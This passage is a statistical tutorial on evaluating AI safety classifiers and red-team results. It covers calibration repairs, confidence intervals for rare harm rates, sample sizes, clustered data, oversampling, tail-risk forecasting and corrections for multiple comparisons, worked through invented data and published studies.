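With only 40 harmful conversations, Platt scaling is a safer choice than isotonic regression, because it estimates only two numbers, while isotonic regression estimates one for each group. Isotonic regression has a lower ECE, 0.001 against 0.009, but a perfectly calibrated classifier would average about 0.010 on a sample of this size, so an ECE of 0.001 is a sign that the method has fitted the noise. The company has to judge any repair on labels that it did not use for fitting. Isotonic regression becomes more attractive with thousands of labels, enough to check whether the true curve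 has a shape that Platt scaling cannot fit.

The labels used for fitting should also come from the traffic on which the company will use the scores. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. The benefit was much smaller than in Hu's study, where the fitting and test items came from the same pool. WildGuard's average ECE for prompts fell only from 14.4 to 14.0 percent, and MD-Judge's average ECE for responses rose from 11.4 to 14.5 percent. A fitted correction can also stop working when the traffic changes.

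Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures the probability a guard gives each label on a blank input, then adjusts every score to cancel any difference between them. This reduced the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards. The exception was WildGuard, which gave "safe" a probability of 99.5 percent when its input was a single space, so the correction multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by about 200. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3 to 0.1 percent on the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 percent on OpenAI's mixed data. A high probability of "safe" on an input with no evidence of harm may correctly reflect the base rate.

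### Which repairs can change the ranking

Like temperature scaling, multiplying all the odds by the same number preserves the order of the scores. Platt scaling does too, as long as the slope is positive. A negative slope would reverse the order, but it would also mean that higher scores went with less harm, and the company should find out why before repairing anything.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it can create ties. In the invented data, it gives tiers 3 and 4 the same score, which raises AUROC from 0.771 to 0.773 because the tiers were slightly out of order in the sample. On new data, the tie could just as easily lower AUROC, since it discards any information in the classifier's scores about the difference between the tiers.

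Any of these methods can change the overall ranking if the company fits it separately for different groups. In the earlier invented example, the harm rate was 2 percent in language A and 10 percent in language B, in every tier. Fitting each language separately would give every conversation in language B a higher score than every conversation in language A. The new scores would be calibrated in both languages, and AUROC over all the traffic would rise, but the ranking within each language would still be worthless. At a threshold of 0.05, the company would flag everyone who writes in language B.

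## Working with few cases and rare harms

The invented sample has 1,000 labelled conversations, but most of what the company can learn from it depends on the 40 harmful ones. When harm is rare, the standard error of a harm rate is roughly the rate divided by √k, where k is the number of harmful cases. With 40 harmful cases, the overall rate of 4 percent has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, or 16 percent of the rate. Tier 1 has 400 conversations but only 4 harmful ones, so the standard error of its 1 percent rate is about half the rate. If the company labelled 4,000 tier 1 conversations and still found only 4 harmful ones, the estimated rate would fall to 0.1 percent, but the standard error would still be about half the rate.

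### Four intervals for a harm rate

The best-known confidence interval for a rate, r, in n cases is the normal interval:

r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

For the invented tier 4, with 7 harmful conversations out of 100, the formula gives an interval of 2.0 to 12.0 percent. The formula works badly when harmful cases are few. It calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so an unusually low count also makes the estimate look unusually precise. The interval is also symmetrical, although the true rate can be further above an observed rate near zero than below it. With 3 harmful conversations out of 400, the lower limit would be negative.

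Wilson's method instead goes through the possible true rates and keeps those that a z-test would not reject, using the standard error that each of those rates implies. With z = 1.96, the limits are

(r + z² / 2n ± z × √(r × (1 − r) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

For tier 4 this is (0.089 ± 0.054) / 1.038, or 3.4 to 13.7 percent.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. Its lower limit for tier 4 is 2.9 percent, because at that rate 7 or more harmful conversations would turn up in 2.5 percent of samples. Its upper limit is 13.9 percent, because at that rate 7 or fewer would also turn up in 2.5 percent of samples. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts with a distribution of plausible rates and updates it with the data. In effect, it adds half a harmful case and half a harmless one to the counts, then takes the middle 95 percent of the updated distribution.

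| Tier (invented data) | Harmful | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 400 | 0.0–2.0% | 0.4–2.5% | 0.3–2.5% | 0.3–2.4% |
| 4 | 7 of 100 | 2.0–12.0% | 3.4–13.7% | 2.9–13.9% | 3.2–13.2% |
| 5 | 11 of 50 | 10.5–33.5% | 12.8–35.2% | 11.5–36.0% | 12.3–34.8% |

The normal interval has the lowest upper limit in every row, so it is most likely to make a tier look safer than it is.

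*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often interval estimates contain the true rate, using 80,000 small simulated data sets with known true rates. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval in large samples. With 100 cases, 95 percent normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, and they did so less often with fewer cases. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian one contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time at every sample size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

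The true rates in that study were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were as low as a typical harm rate. The Bayesian method also assumed this even spread, which favoured it, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it generally did at least as well as the normal interval with other spreads too. Arawjo included rates as low as 2 percent, with samples of 15 to 100.

| Interval | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst setting |
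|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% |

The normal and bootstrap intervals fail so badly because small samples often contain no cases of a rare outcome. The normal interval then has zero width, and so does the bootstrap interval, since resampling harmless conversations cannot produce a harmful one.

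Both studies recommend Wilson's interval for a single rate and advise against the bootstrap in small samples. They disagree about how to compare two systems on the same cases. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo found that this method performs worse beyond about 125 cases and prefers the Bonett-Price interval, a normal interval with a small adjustment to the counts. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of two classifiers, the second classifier alone flagged 9 of the 40 harmful conversations, and the first alone flagged 3. The Bonett-Price interval for the 15-point difference in recall runs from about −3 to +31 points.

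*PresenceBench* (2026) is a good model for reporting small counts. Human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 chatbot cases, a rate of 3.6 percent with an exact interval of 1.9 to 6.1 percent. One version of the chatbot failed in 6 of 72 cases and another in 1 of 72. The interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, which includes zero, so the paper presents the difference only as a hypothesis for later work.

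### When there are no harmful cases

Suppose reviewers find no harm in 300 conversations from a tier. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. Rates up to about 1 percent are therefore still compatible with the data. The shortcut is the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases. (A two-sided 95 percent interval has a slightly higher limit, about 1.2 percent.)

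With no harm in 30 conversations, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 10 percent. A company that labelled so few could not rule out that its lowest tier has a harm rate as high as the 8 percent observed in tier 3 of the invented example. The rule also assumes correct labels. If reviewers miss half of the harmful conversations, finding no harm in 300 conversations rules out only rates above about 2 percent.

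*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, and calculates the factor by which a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate. The example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Rates compared | Effect of 520 clean results on the odds | Clean results needed to cut the odds tenfold |
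|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Divides them by 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Divides them by 1.3 | About 4,600 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Divides them by 1.03 | About 46,000 |

A test with no harmful answers is therefore strong evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about very rare ones. Between the two lowest rates in the table, one harmful answer in 520 nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, so it is much stronger evidence than finding none. Between the two highest rates, one harmful answer still favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1 percent would have produced about five.

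Kaur also shows that even 100,000 clean results cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This limit applies to independent trials with a fixed set of prompts. Testers who search for weaknesses can learn more from each attempt, provided their methods succeed much more often against an unsafe model than against a safe one.

Sampling only a few answers per prompt causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found no failures in three answers for 81.7 percent of prompt-model combinations. But a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in five would also show no failures in three answers about half the time.

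### Deciding how many cases to label

To have an 80 percent chance (80 percent power) of distinguishing two harm rates, p₁ and p₂, at the 5 percent level, a company needs about this many labels in each tier:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The next table applies the formula to neighbouring invented tiers, treating their observed rates as the true rates.

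| Rates (invented data) | Labels needed per tier | Harmful cases expected in the two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 7% and 22% | 83 | 24 |
| 2% and 8% | 203 | 20 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 69 |
| 8% and 7% | 10,900 | 1,630 |

Halving the difference between two tiers' harm rates roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. If harm is rarer but the ratio between the rates stays the same, a study needs more labels but about the same number of harmful cases. Distinguishing 0.1 from 0.2 percent takes about 23,500 labels per tier, ten times as many as distinguishing 1 from 2 percent, but the two tiers together would still contain about 70 harmful cases. A company planning a study of rare harm can use that number to estimate how many conversations it must read.

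*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the study would detect 80 percent of the time. It does not report the power to detect the observed difference, which some researchers calculate after collecting their data, because that power adds nothing to the p-value. For the invented tiers 3 and 4, the difference has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 3.4, or about 9.5 points. The real figure is nearer 13 points, because a higher harm rate in tier 4 would also increase the standard error.

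### A claim that needed more than two public benchmarks

In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that o1 refused more harmful requests than existing models and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. In their position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, first released in March 2025, Beyer and colleagues checked the comparison between o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts they estimated from a published graph.

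| Benchmark | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 harmful requests) | 274 | 247 | 2.90 | 0.004 |
| XSTest (250 harmless prompts that look dangerous) | 232 | 222 | 1.55 | 0.12 |

The public data supported only one of the claim's two parts. If the true rates on XSTest were the observed 92.8 and 88.8 percent, a test with 250 prompts would detect the difference only about a third of the time. The formula above gives a required sample size of about 820 prompts per model.

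Even the StrongREJECT result depended on the labels. The original paper also reported human judgements, according to which the two models handled 92 and 90 percent of the requests correctly. Beyer and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.38 for that difference. They consider the paper's overall finding sound, but only because OpenAI had also tested the models on larger internal data sets.

Their tests are not conclusive, because they treat the two models' results as separate samples although both models answered the same prompts. McNemar's test would be more suitable, but it requires the number of prompts on which the models differed. On XSTest, that number could be from 10 to 46. If it was 10, all in o1's favour, the p-value would be 0.002. If it was 46, split 28 to 18, the p-value would be about 0.18. The published totals are not enough to determine the p-value, which is a good reason to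 publish results for each prompt.

### Cases that come in clusters

The calculations so far treat cases as independent, but cases in safety data are often related, because testers write several variants of each prompt and some users send many messages. A group of related cases is called a cluster, and it gives the company less information than the same number of unrelated cases would.

The loss depends on the number of cases per cluster, m, and the within-cluster correlation, ρ. This is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. It is 0 if variants of a prompt are no more alike than unrelated prompts, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

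design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 1,000 invented conversations were 100 prompts with ten variants each, and ρ were 0.2. The design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the sample would carry as much information as 1,000 / 2.8, or about 357, independent conversations. Standard errors would grow by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.67. If all the variants of a prompt fell in the same tier, the trend test's z would drop from 6.98 to about 4.2, and its p-value would rise from about 3 in 10¹² to about 3 in 100,000. The Wilson interval for tier 4 would widen from 3.4–13.7 percent to roughly 2–20 percent.

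This correction can be too severe when variants of the same prompt fall in different risk tiers. Comparing two variants of the same prompt cancels out whatever they have in common, so clustering can make the comparison more precise. *Who Gets Named* (2026) applies the design effect when it compares groups of prompts, but not when it compares models that all answered the same prompts. Four models answered each of its 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

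Correlation between cases can greatly reduce the precision of an estimate. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, draws its questions from a limited set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, meaning the variance was about 40 times what it would be if the questions were independent. This raised the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, too wide to separate the three leading models.

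A tiny correlation can matter when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models of similar ability on a benchmark with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The typical correlation was 0.001, but the typical design effect was 1.88, and one pair of models had a design effect of 31.5. The paper multiplies the required sample size by the design effect. By that rule, distinguishing harm rates of 8 and 7 percent in the invented example would take about 30,500 conversations per tier instead of 10,900.

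Adding more variants of the same prompts soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that a cluster can never be worth more than 1 / ρ independent cases. With ρ at 0.2, that is five, however many variants the testers write. The company would do better to use more prompts: with 500 prompts and two variants of each, the same 1,000 conversations would be worth about 833 independent cases. The limit also applies when testers ask a judge the same question repeatedly. In that paper's main experiment, ten ratings of one item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

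### Three ways to allow for clusters

Clustered standard errors add a term to the usual variance. For every pair of cases in the same cluster, the analyst multiplies their deviations from the overall rate, adds up the products and divides by n². Suppose one user wrote 5 of the 11 harmful conversations in the invented tier 5, and nobody else wrote more than one conversation in the tier. Each of the five deviates from the tier's rate of 0.22 by 0.78. Counting each pair in both orders gives 20 products of 0.61, which sum to 12.2. Dividing by 50² gives 0.0049, which is added to the usual variance of 0.0034. The standard error rises from 5.9 to 9.1 points, and the normal interval widens from 10.5–33.5 percent to about 4–40 percent.

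The cluster bootstrap resamples whole users or prompts, and the company could use it for AUROC. *Who Gets Named* resampled its prompts 10,000 times to compute some of its confidence intervals. It also fitted a regression that allows for correlated answers, to check the standard errors.

A hierarchical model gives each cluster its own harm rate, assumes that these rates vary around a common average, and estimates the average and the amount of variation together. If clusters appear to differ a lot, the interval widens, and its width depends less on the number of cases and more on the number of clusters.

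In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered samples, only a Bayesian hierarchical model gave intervals that contained the true value as often as intended. Clustered standard errors were still too small. The comparison favours the hierarchical model because the researchers generated the data from the same kind of model. Real clusters may not fit the model's assumptions, for instance if nearly all users are harmless and a few are persistently malicious.

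None of these methods works well with only a few clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics* warns that its correlations are uncertain because they come from just 14 subjects. A company with thousands of users can have the same problem if only three of them wrote anything harmful. The bootstrap then depends on how often it redraws those three, and the hierarchical model depends heavily on its prior.

When the data are too sparse to estimate ρ, the company can try several values. In the invented example with ten variants per prompt, the trend test's z is 6.98 if ρ is 0, about 4.2 if it is 0.2 and about 3.0 if it is 0.5. The trend is significant at all three values, so the conclusion does not depend on knowing ρ exactly.

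### Oversampling the likely cases

If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. A company can look harder where harm is likely and then reweight the results, as with sampling by tier. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that does this every day at Pinterest. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a policy:

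1. Give each item a sampling weight equal to its number of views multiplied by its risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that no item has a zero chance.
2. Draw a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
3. Label the sampled items without using the risk score as a label.
4. Divide each item's views by its chance of selection. Add up the results for the violating items and divide by the total for all sampled items.

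Because of the reweighting, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, which matters when the score comes from the classifier under test. Dobi and colleagues treat the number of violating items in the sample as the main constraint for rare harms. Relying more heavily on the score raises that number but makes the weights more uneven, so a few items can dominate the estimate.

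An invented example shows how much the gain depends on the classifier. Suppose severe harm occurs in 0.1 percent of conversations, and tier 5 has 5 percent of the traffic but 80 percent of the severe harm. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain one severe case on average, while a sample of 500 from tier 5 and 500 from the other tiers would contain about eight. The standard error of the overall rate would fall only from 0.10 to 0.07 percentage points, because a fifth of the severe harm is spread across the other 95 percent of traffic. About nine times in ten, the 500 conversations from the other tiers would contain no severe case, and the estimate would average 0.08 percent. Most of the remaining times, they would contain one severe case, which alone would add 0.19 points to the estimate.

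When harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as with the invented judge in tier 1. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms. They also have experts check the most influential items when the measured rate jumps.

### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so sampling more conversations does not reveal everything about a prompt, and a harmless label on one answer is weak evidence that the prompt is safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when they took only its most predictable answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

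Generating 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal signals and sampled answers from that version. They then weighted each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in five. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 would be that harmful answer. Each would have a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimated rate for the original model would be 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably not include the harmful answer at all.

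The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is less informative for the rarest answers, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure them well. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the unsafe version must be able to produce the same harmful answers as the original. A judge labelled the answers, so its errors carry over into the estimates.

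Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get past safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the Phi-4 model rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. A company that tests only one wording of each prompt could therefore misestimate the risk by several orders of magnitude.

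### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

A test of 1,000 prompts cannot contain many one-in-100,000 prompts, but the riskiest ones it does contain may show how quickly risk grows further out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate in this way. They start with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour:

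1. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each, calculate the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that the points will lie close to a line for many kinds of data.
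4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000, say, would exceed.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. The method forecast too low a value 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72 percent of the time.

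Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a proxy for useful instructions. The forecasts also depend on ten queries, so a different test set could change them noticeably. They also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers have good reason to send different ones.

Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a similar forecast. They used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. That makes the task easier than forecasting risk for requests nobody has tested.

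For some questions, a company with risk tiers can still use a forecast that is off by a factor of ten. Such a forecast could show that a tier with no observed harm will probably produce some once traffic grows a hundredfold, but not whether that tier is safer than the next one if their true harm rates differ by a factor of two.

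## Correcting for many comparisons

If no real effects exist, twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). An ordinary evaluation of a safety classifier can easily include more than twenty tests.

Suppose the invented company compares two classifiers across six harm categories and four languages. That makes 48 tables, each with its own trend test. Checking the residual for each of the five tiers in every table adds 240 tests. Even if both classifiers' scores were unrelated to harm, about 14 of the 288 p-values would fall below 0.05. Trying three thresholds, or reporting both recall and precision, multiplies the count again.

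A correction for multiple comparisons should count every test that was run, including those that are not reported. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistical software library, ranks nine language models and highlights the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. It corrects for all 36 pairs because the software tested them all. After the correction, three of the eight neighbouring pairs are too close to separate.

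The chance of a false finding is harder to calculate when tests share data. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six pairwise tests gave at least one false finding 19 percent of the time, almost four times the intended rate. Because the tests overlap, this is lower than the 26 percent expected from six independent tests.

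### Any false finding, or the share that are false

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false.

In a hypothetical audit, a company tests 100 groups of users for classifier failures, and 10 of the groups have real ones. If each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real failure, the company finds 8 of the 10 on average. With a p-value cut-off of 0.05, it also gets an average of 4.5 false findings from the other 90 groups. The family-wise error rate is about 99 percent if the tests are independent, and roughly 36 percent of the findings are false. The cut-off therefore doesn't limit either the family-wise error rate or the share of false findings to 5 percent.

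The false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions of a study, so any single list of findings can contain a larger share of false ones than that average. If no group has a real failure, every finding is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

### Three corrections for the five tiers

Each of the five invented tiers has an adjusted residual, which compares its harm rate with that of the other tiers. Three standard methods determine which of the five p-values are small enough to count as significant.

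The **Bonferroni** correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the cut-off for each of the five tiers is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. The chance of any false finding is then at most 5 × 0.01, or 5 percent.

**Holm's method** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 5, the next smallest with 0.05 / 4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its cut-off. The cut-off can rise after each rejection because fewer null hypotheses remain that could produce a first false finding. Holm controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and always keeps at least as many findings.

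**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate. Each p-value's cut-off is 0.05 times its rank, counting from the smallest, divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its own cut-off counts as significant, and so does every smaller one.

| Tier (invented data) | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 3 in 10¹¹ | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
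| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Tiers 5, 1 and 3 remain significant under both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, tier 2 is significant as well as those three. If tier 3's p-value had been 0.012, it would have remained significant under Holm but not under Bonferroni.

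Software often reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the Benjamini-Hochberg version. This method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, divides by its rank, and takes the smallest result among that p-value and all larger ones. For tier 2, the adjusted value is 0.035 × 5 / 4, or 0.044, compared with 0.070 under Holm's method.

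A borderline result can depend on the choice of method, even when every method is defensible. Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. When the same data were analysed with another, equally suitable statistical model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033.

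### Using the dependence between tests

The tiers' residuals are not independent. With 40 harmful conversations in total, an excess in one tier means a shortfall elsewhere. Under the null hypothesis, the correlation between two adjusted residuals is

−√(n₁ × n₂ / ((N − n₁) × (N − n₂)))

where n₁ and n₂ are the tier sizes. It is −0.53 for tiers 1 and 2 and −0.08 for tiers 4 and 5. Bonferroni and Holm work under any dependence. The usual proof for Benjamini-Hochberg covers independent tests and some positively correlated ones, but not negatively correlated ones like these. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli, which allows any dependence, divides the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28. It would drop tier 2, so the case for that tier is weak.

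A permutation test can account for the dependence between the residuals instead of assuming the worst case. For each shuffle of the labels, the company records only the largest absolute value among the five residuals. The adjusted p-value of a real residual is the share of shuffles in which this recorded value is at least as large as the real residual's absolute value.

For tier 3, the permutation method gives about 0.04, slightly more than Bonferroni's 0.034. It is no improvement here because most tiers overlap little, and because tiers with few expected harmful conversations produce large residuals more often than a normal distribution would.

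Shuffling improves on Bonferroni much more when tests are nearly copies of each other. If a company tests recall at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.61, the two sets of flagged conversations will be almost identical. Bonferroni still corrects for two tests, while shuffling corrects for hardly more than one.

### How the corrections perform in simulations

Arawjo compared correction methods on simulated evaluations in which 3 to 20 systems answered the same 15 to 1,000 items. Two of the methods, Westfall-Young and Romano-Wolf, build on recording the largest result from resampled data. Both work in steps, removing the strongest finding before testing the next.

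Shaffer's method is a version of Holm's that uses the logical relations between hypotheses instead of resampling. If models A and B differ, C can't equal both of them. So when three models are compared in pairs and one null hypothesis is rejected, at most one of the other two can be true. The next cut-off therefore rises from 0.05 / 3 to 0.05, whereas Holm's method would raise it to 0.05 / 2.

In the table, power is the chance of showing that the best system differs from every other one.

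| Method | Any false finding, yes-or-no data | Power, yes-or-no data | Any false finding, continuous data | Power, continuous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

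The family-wise methods differ by only about two percentage points of power. Benjamini-Hochberg has more power because it controls the false discovery rate, which is a weaker criterion than the family-wise error rate. Its low rate of false findings is expected if none of the simulated systems differed, because the two error rates are then equal.

Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf correction for 30 items or more and Shaffer's for fewer. However, Shaffer is safer for all the comparisons if any group has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome, an exception that matters for safety data. On real yes-or-no benchmark data with ten items, Romano-Wolf produced false findings 7.8 percent of the time. These simulations compare systems on shared items, so they are more relevant to choosing between classifiers than to testing differences between tiers.

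A correction also can't make up for a poor method of computing intervals. In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer compares eight prompts on 20 items, which makes 28 pairs. With bootstrap intervals, even after a correction almost identical to Bonferroni's, at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference about 90 percent of the time. With corrected Bonett-Price intervals, this happened 0.6 percent of the time, but 20 items were enough to rule out the worst prompt in only 3 percent of repetitions, compared with 97 percent for 80 items.

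### Release decisions and searches for weak spots

Controlling the family-wise error rate is appropriate when a single false finding could change a decision. Suppose a company will release a new classifier if it beats the old one on any of six independent measures, each tested at the 5 percent level. Without a correction, a new classifier that is no better than the old one has a 26 percent chance of being released.

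No correction is needed if the company requires proof of adequate recall in all six harm categories. A classifier that is inadequate in one category has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that category's test, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all six. But this rule would also reject most good classifiers. With 80 percent power in each category and independent tests, a good classifier would pass all six only 26 percent of the time.

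In a search for weak spots, each finding leads to more labelling rather than to a release, so a false lead wastes some of the reviewers' time. The false discovery rate is therefore a better fit, and the company could reasonably cap it at 10 or 20 percent.

A strict correction would miss too many real weaknesses in such a search. If an uncorrected test would detect a weakness 80 percent of the time, applying Bonferroni to 48 tests lowers the cut-off to 0.001 and the chance of detection to about 32 percent. Getting back to 80 percent would take 2.2 times as many labels. A classifier can therefore have several serious weaknesses and still show no significant failures after correction, so the company should report the harm rates and their intervals for every group, including those that missed the cut-off.

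### Choosing a winner and reporting its score

All these methods need a list of tests. If a company tries several classifiers, thresholds or harm categories and reports the best result from the same data it used to choose, these methods don't correct for that choice.

Suppose a company tests six classifiers on the same 40 harmful conversations, and each has a true recall of 45 percent. The standard error of each measured recall is about 8 percentage points. If the six results were independent, the highest would average about 55 percent. Because the classifiers score the same conversations, their sampling errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, the highest result would still average about 50 percent, but the classifier that achieved it would average 45 percent on new conversations.

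Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that it inflated the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first with 79.2 percent, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

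The correction by Xu and colleagues repeatedly draws a smaller sample of the tasks, ranks the models on it, and measures how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. It then scales down this average excess to match the full number of tasks. To check the method, they picked winners on half the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It requires results for every candidate, so it doesn't work for a report that mentions only the winner.

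Tuning has the same effect. A company might rewrite a guard's instructions twenty times, checking each version against its labelled conversations. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the best version's score on those conversations may not match the tuned system's score on new ones.

### Remedies and what they cost

With held-out data, the company uses one part of its sample to choose which comparisons to test and another part to test them. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) describes the goal as controlling a test's error rate given that someone chose to run it. Held-out data achieve this because chance patterns that influenced the choice in the first part can't carry over to the second.

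Holding out data makes estimates less precise, severely so when harm is rare. If the invented company held out half of its 40 harmful conversations and the chosen classifier caught 9 of the 20, the interval for recall would run from 26 to 66 percent. With the same recall on all 40, the interval would run from 31 to 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues reduce this loss of precision by freezing a shortlist after tuning, then splitting a fresh set of items many times. In each split, one part determines how much weight each candidate gets and the other part supplies the scores.

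Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, test several promising models in the final evaluation instead of one. They lower the winner's confidence bound to correct for having selected it, using the largest result in each resample. In their simulations, this produced better final models than the usual practice of testing one candidate, especially in small samples, and the bounds were about as good. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add randomness to the choice of winners, which gives shorter intervals than earlier corrections of this kind.

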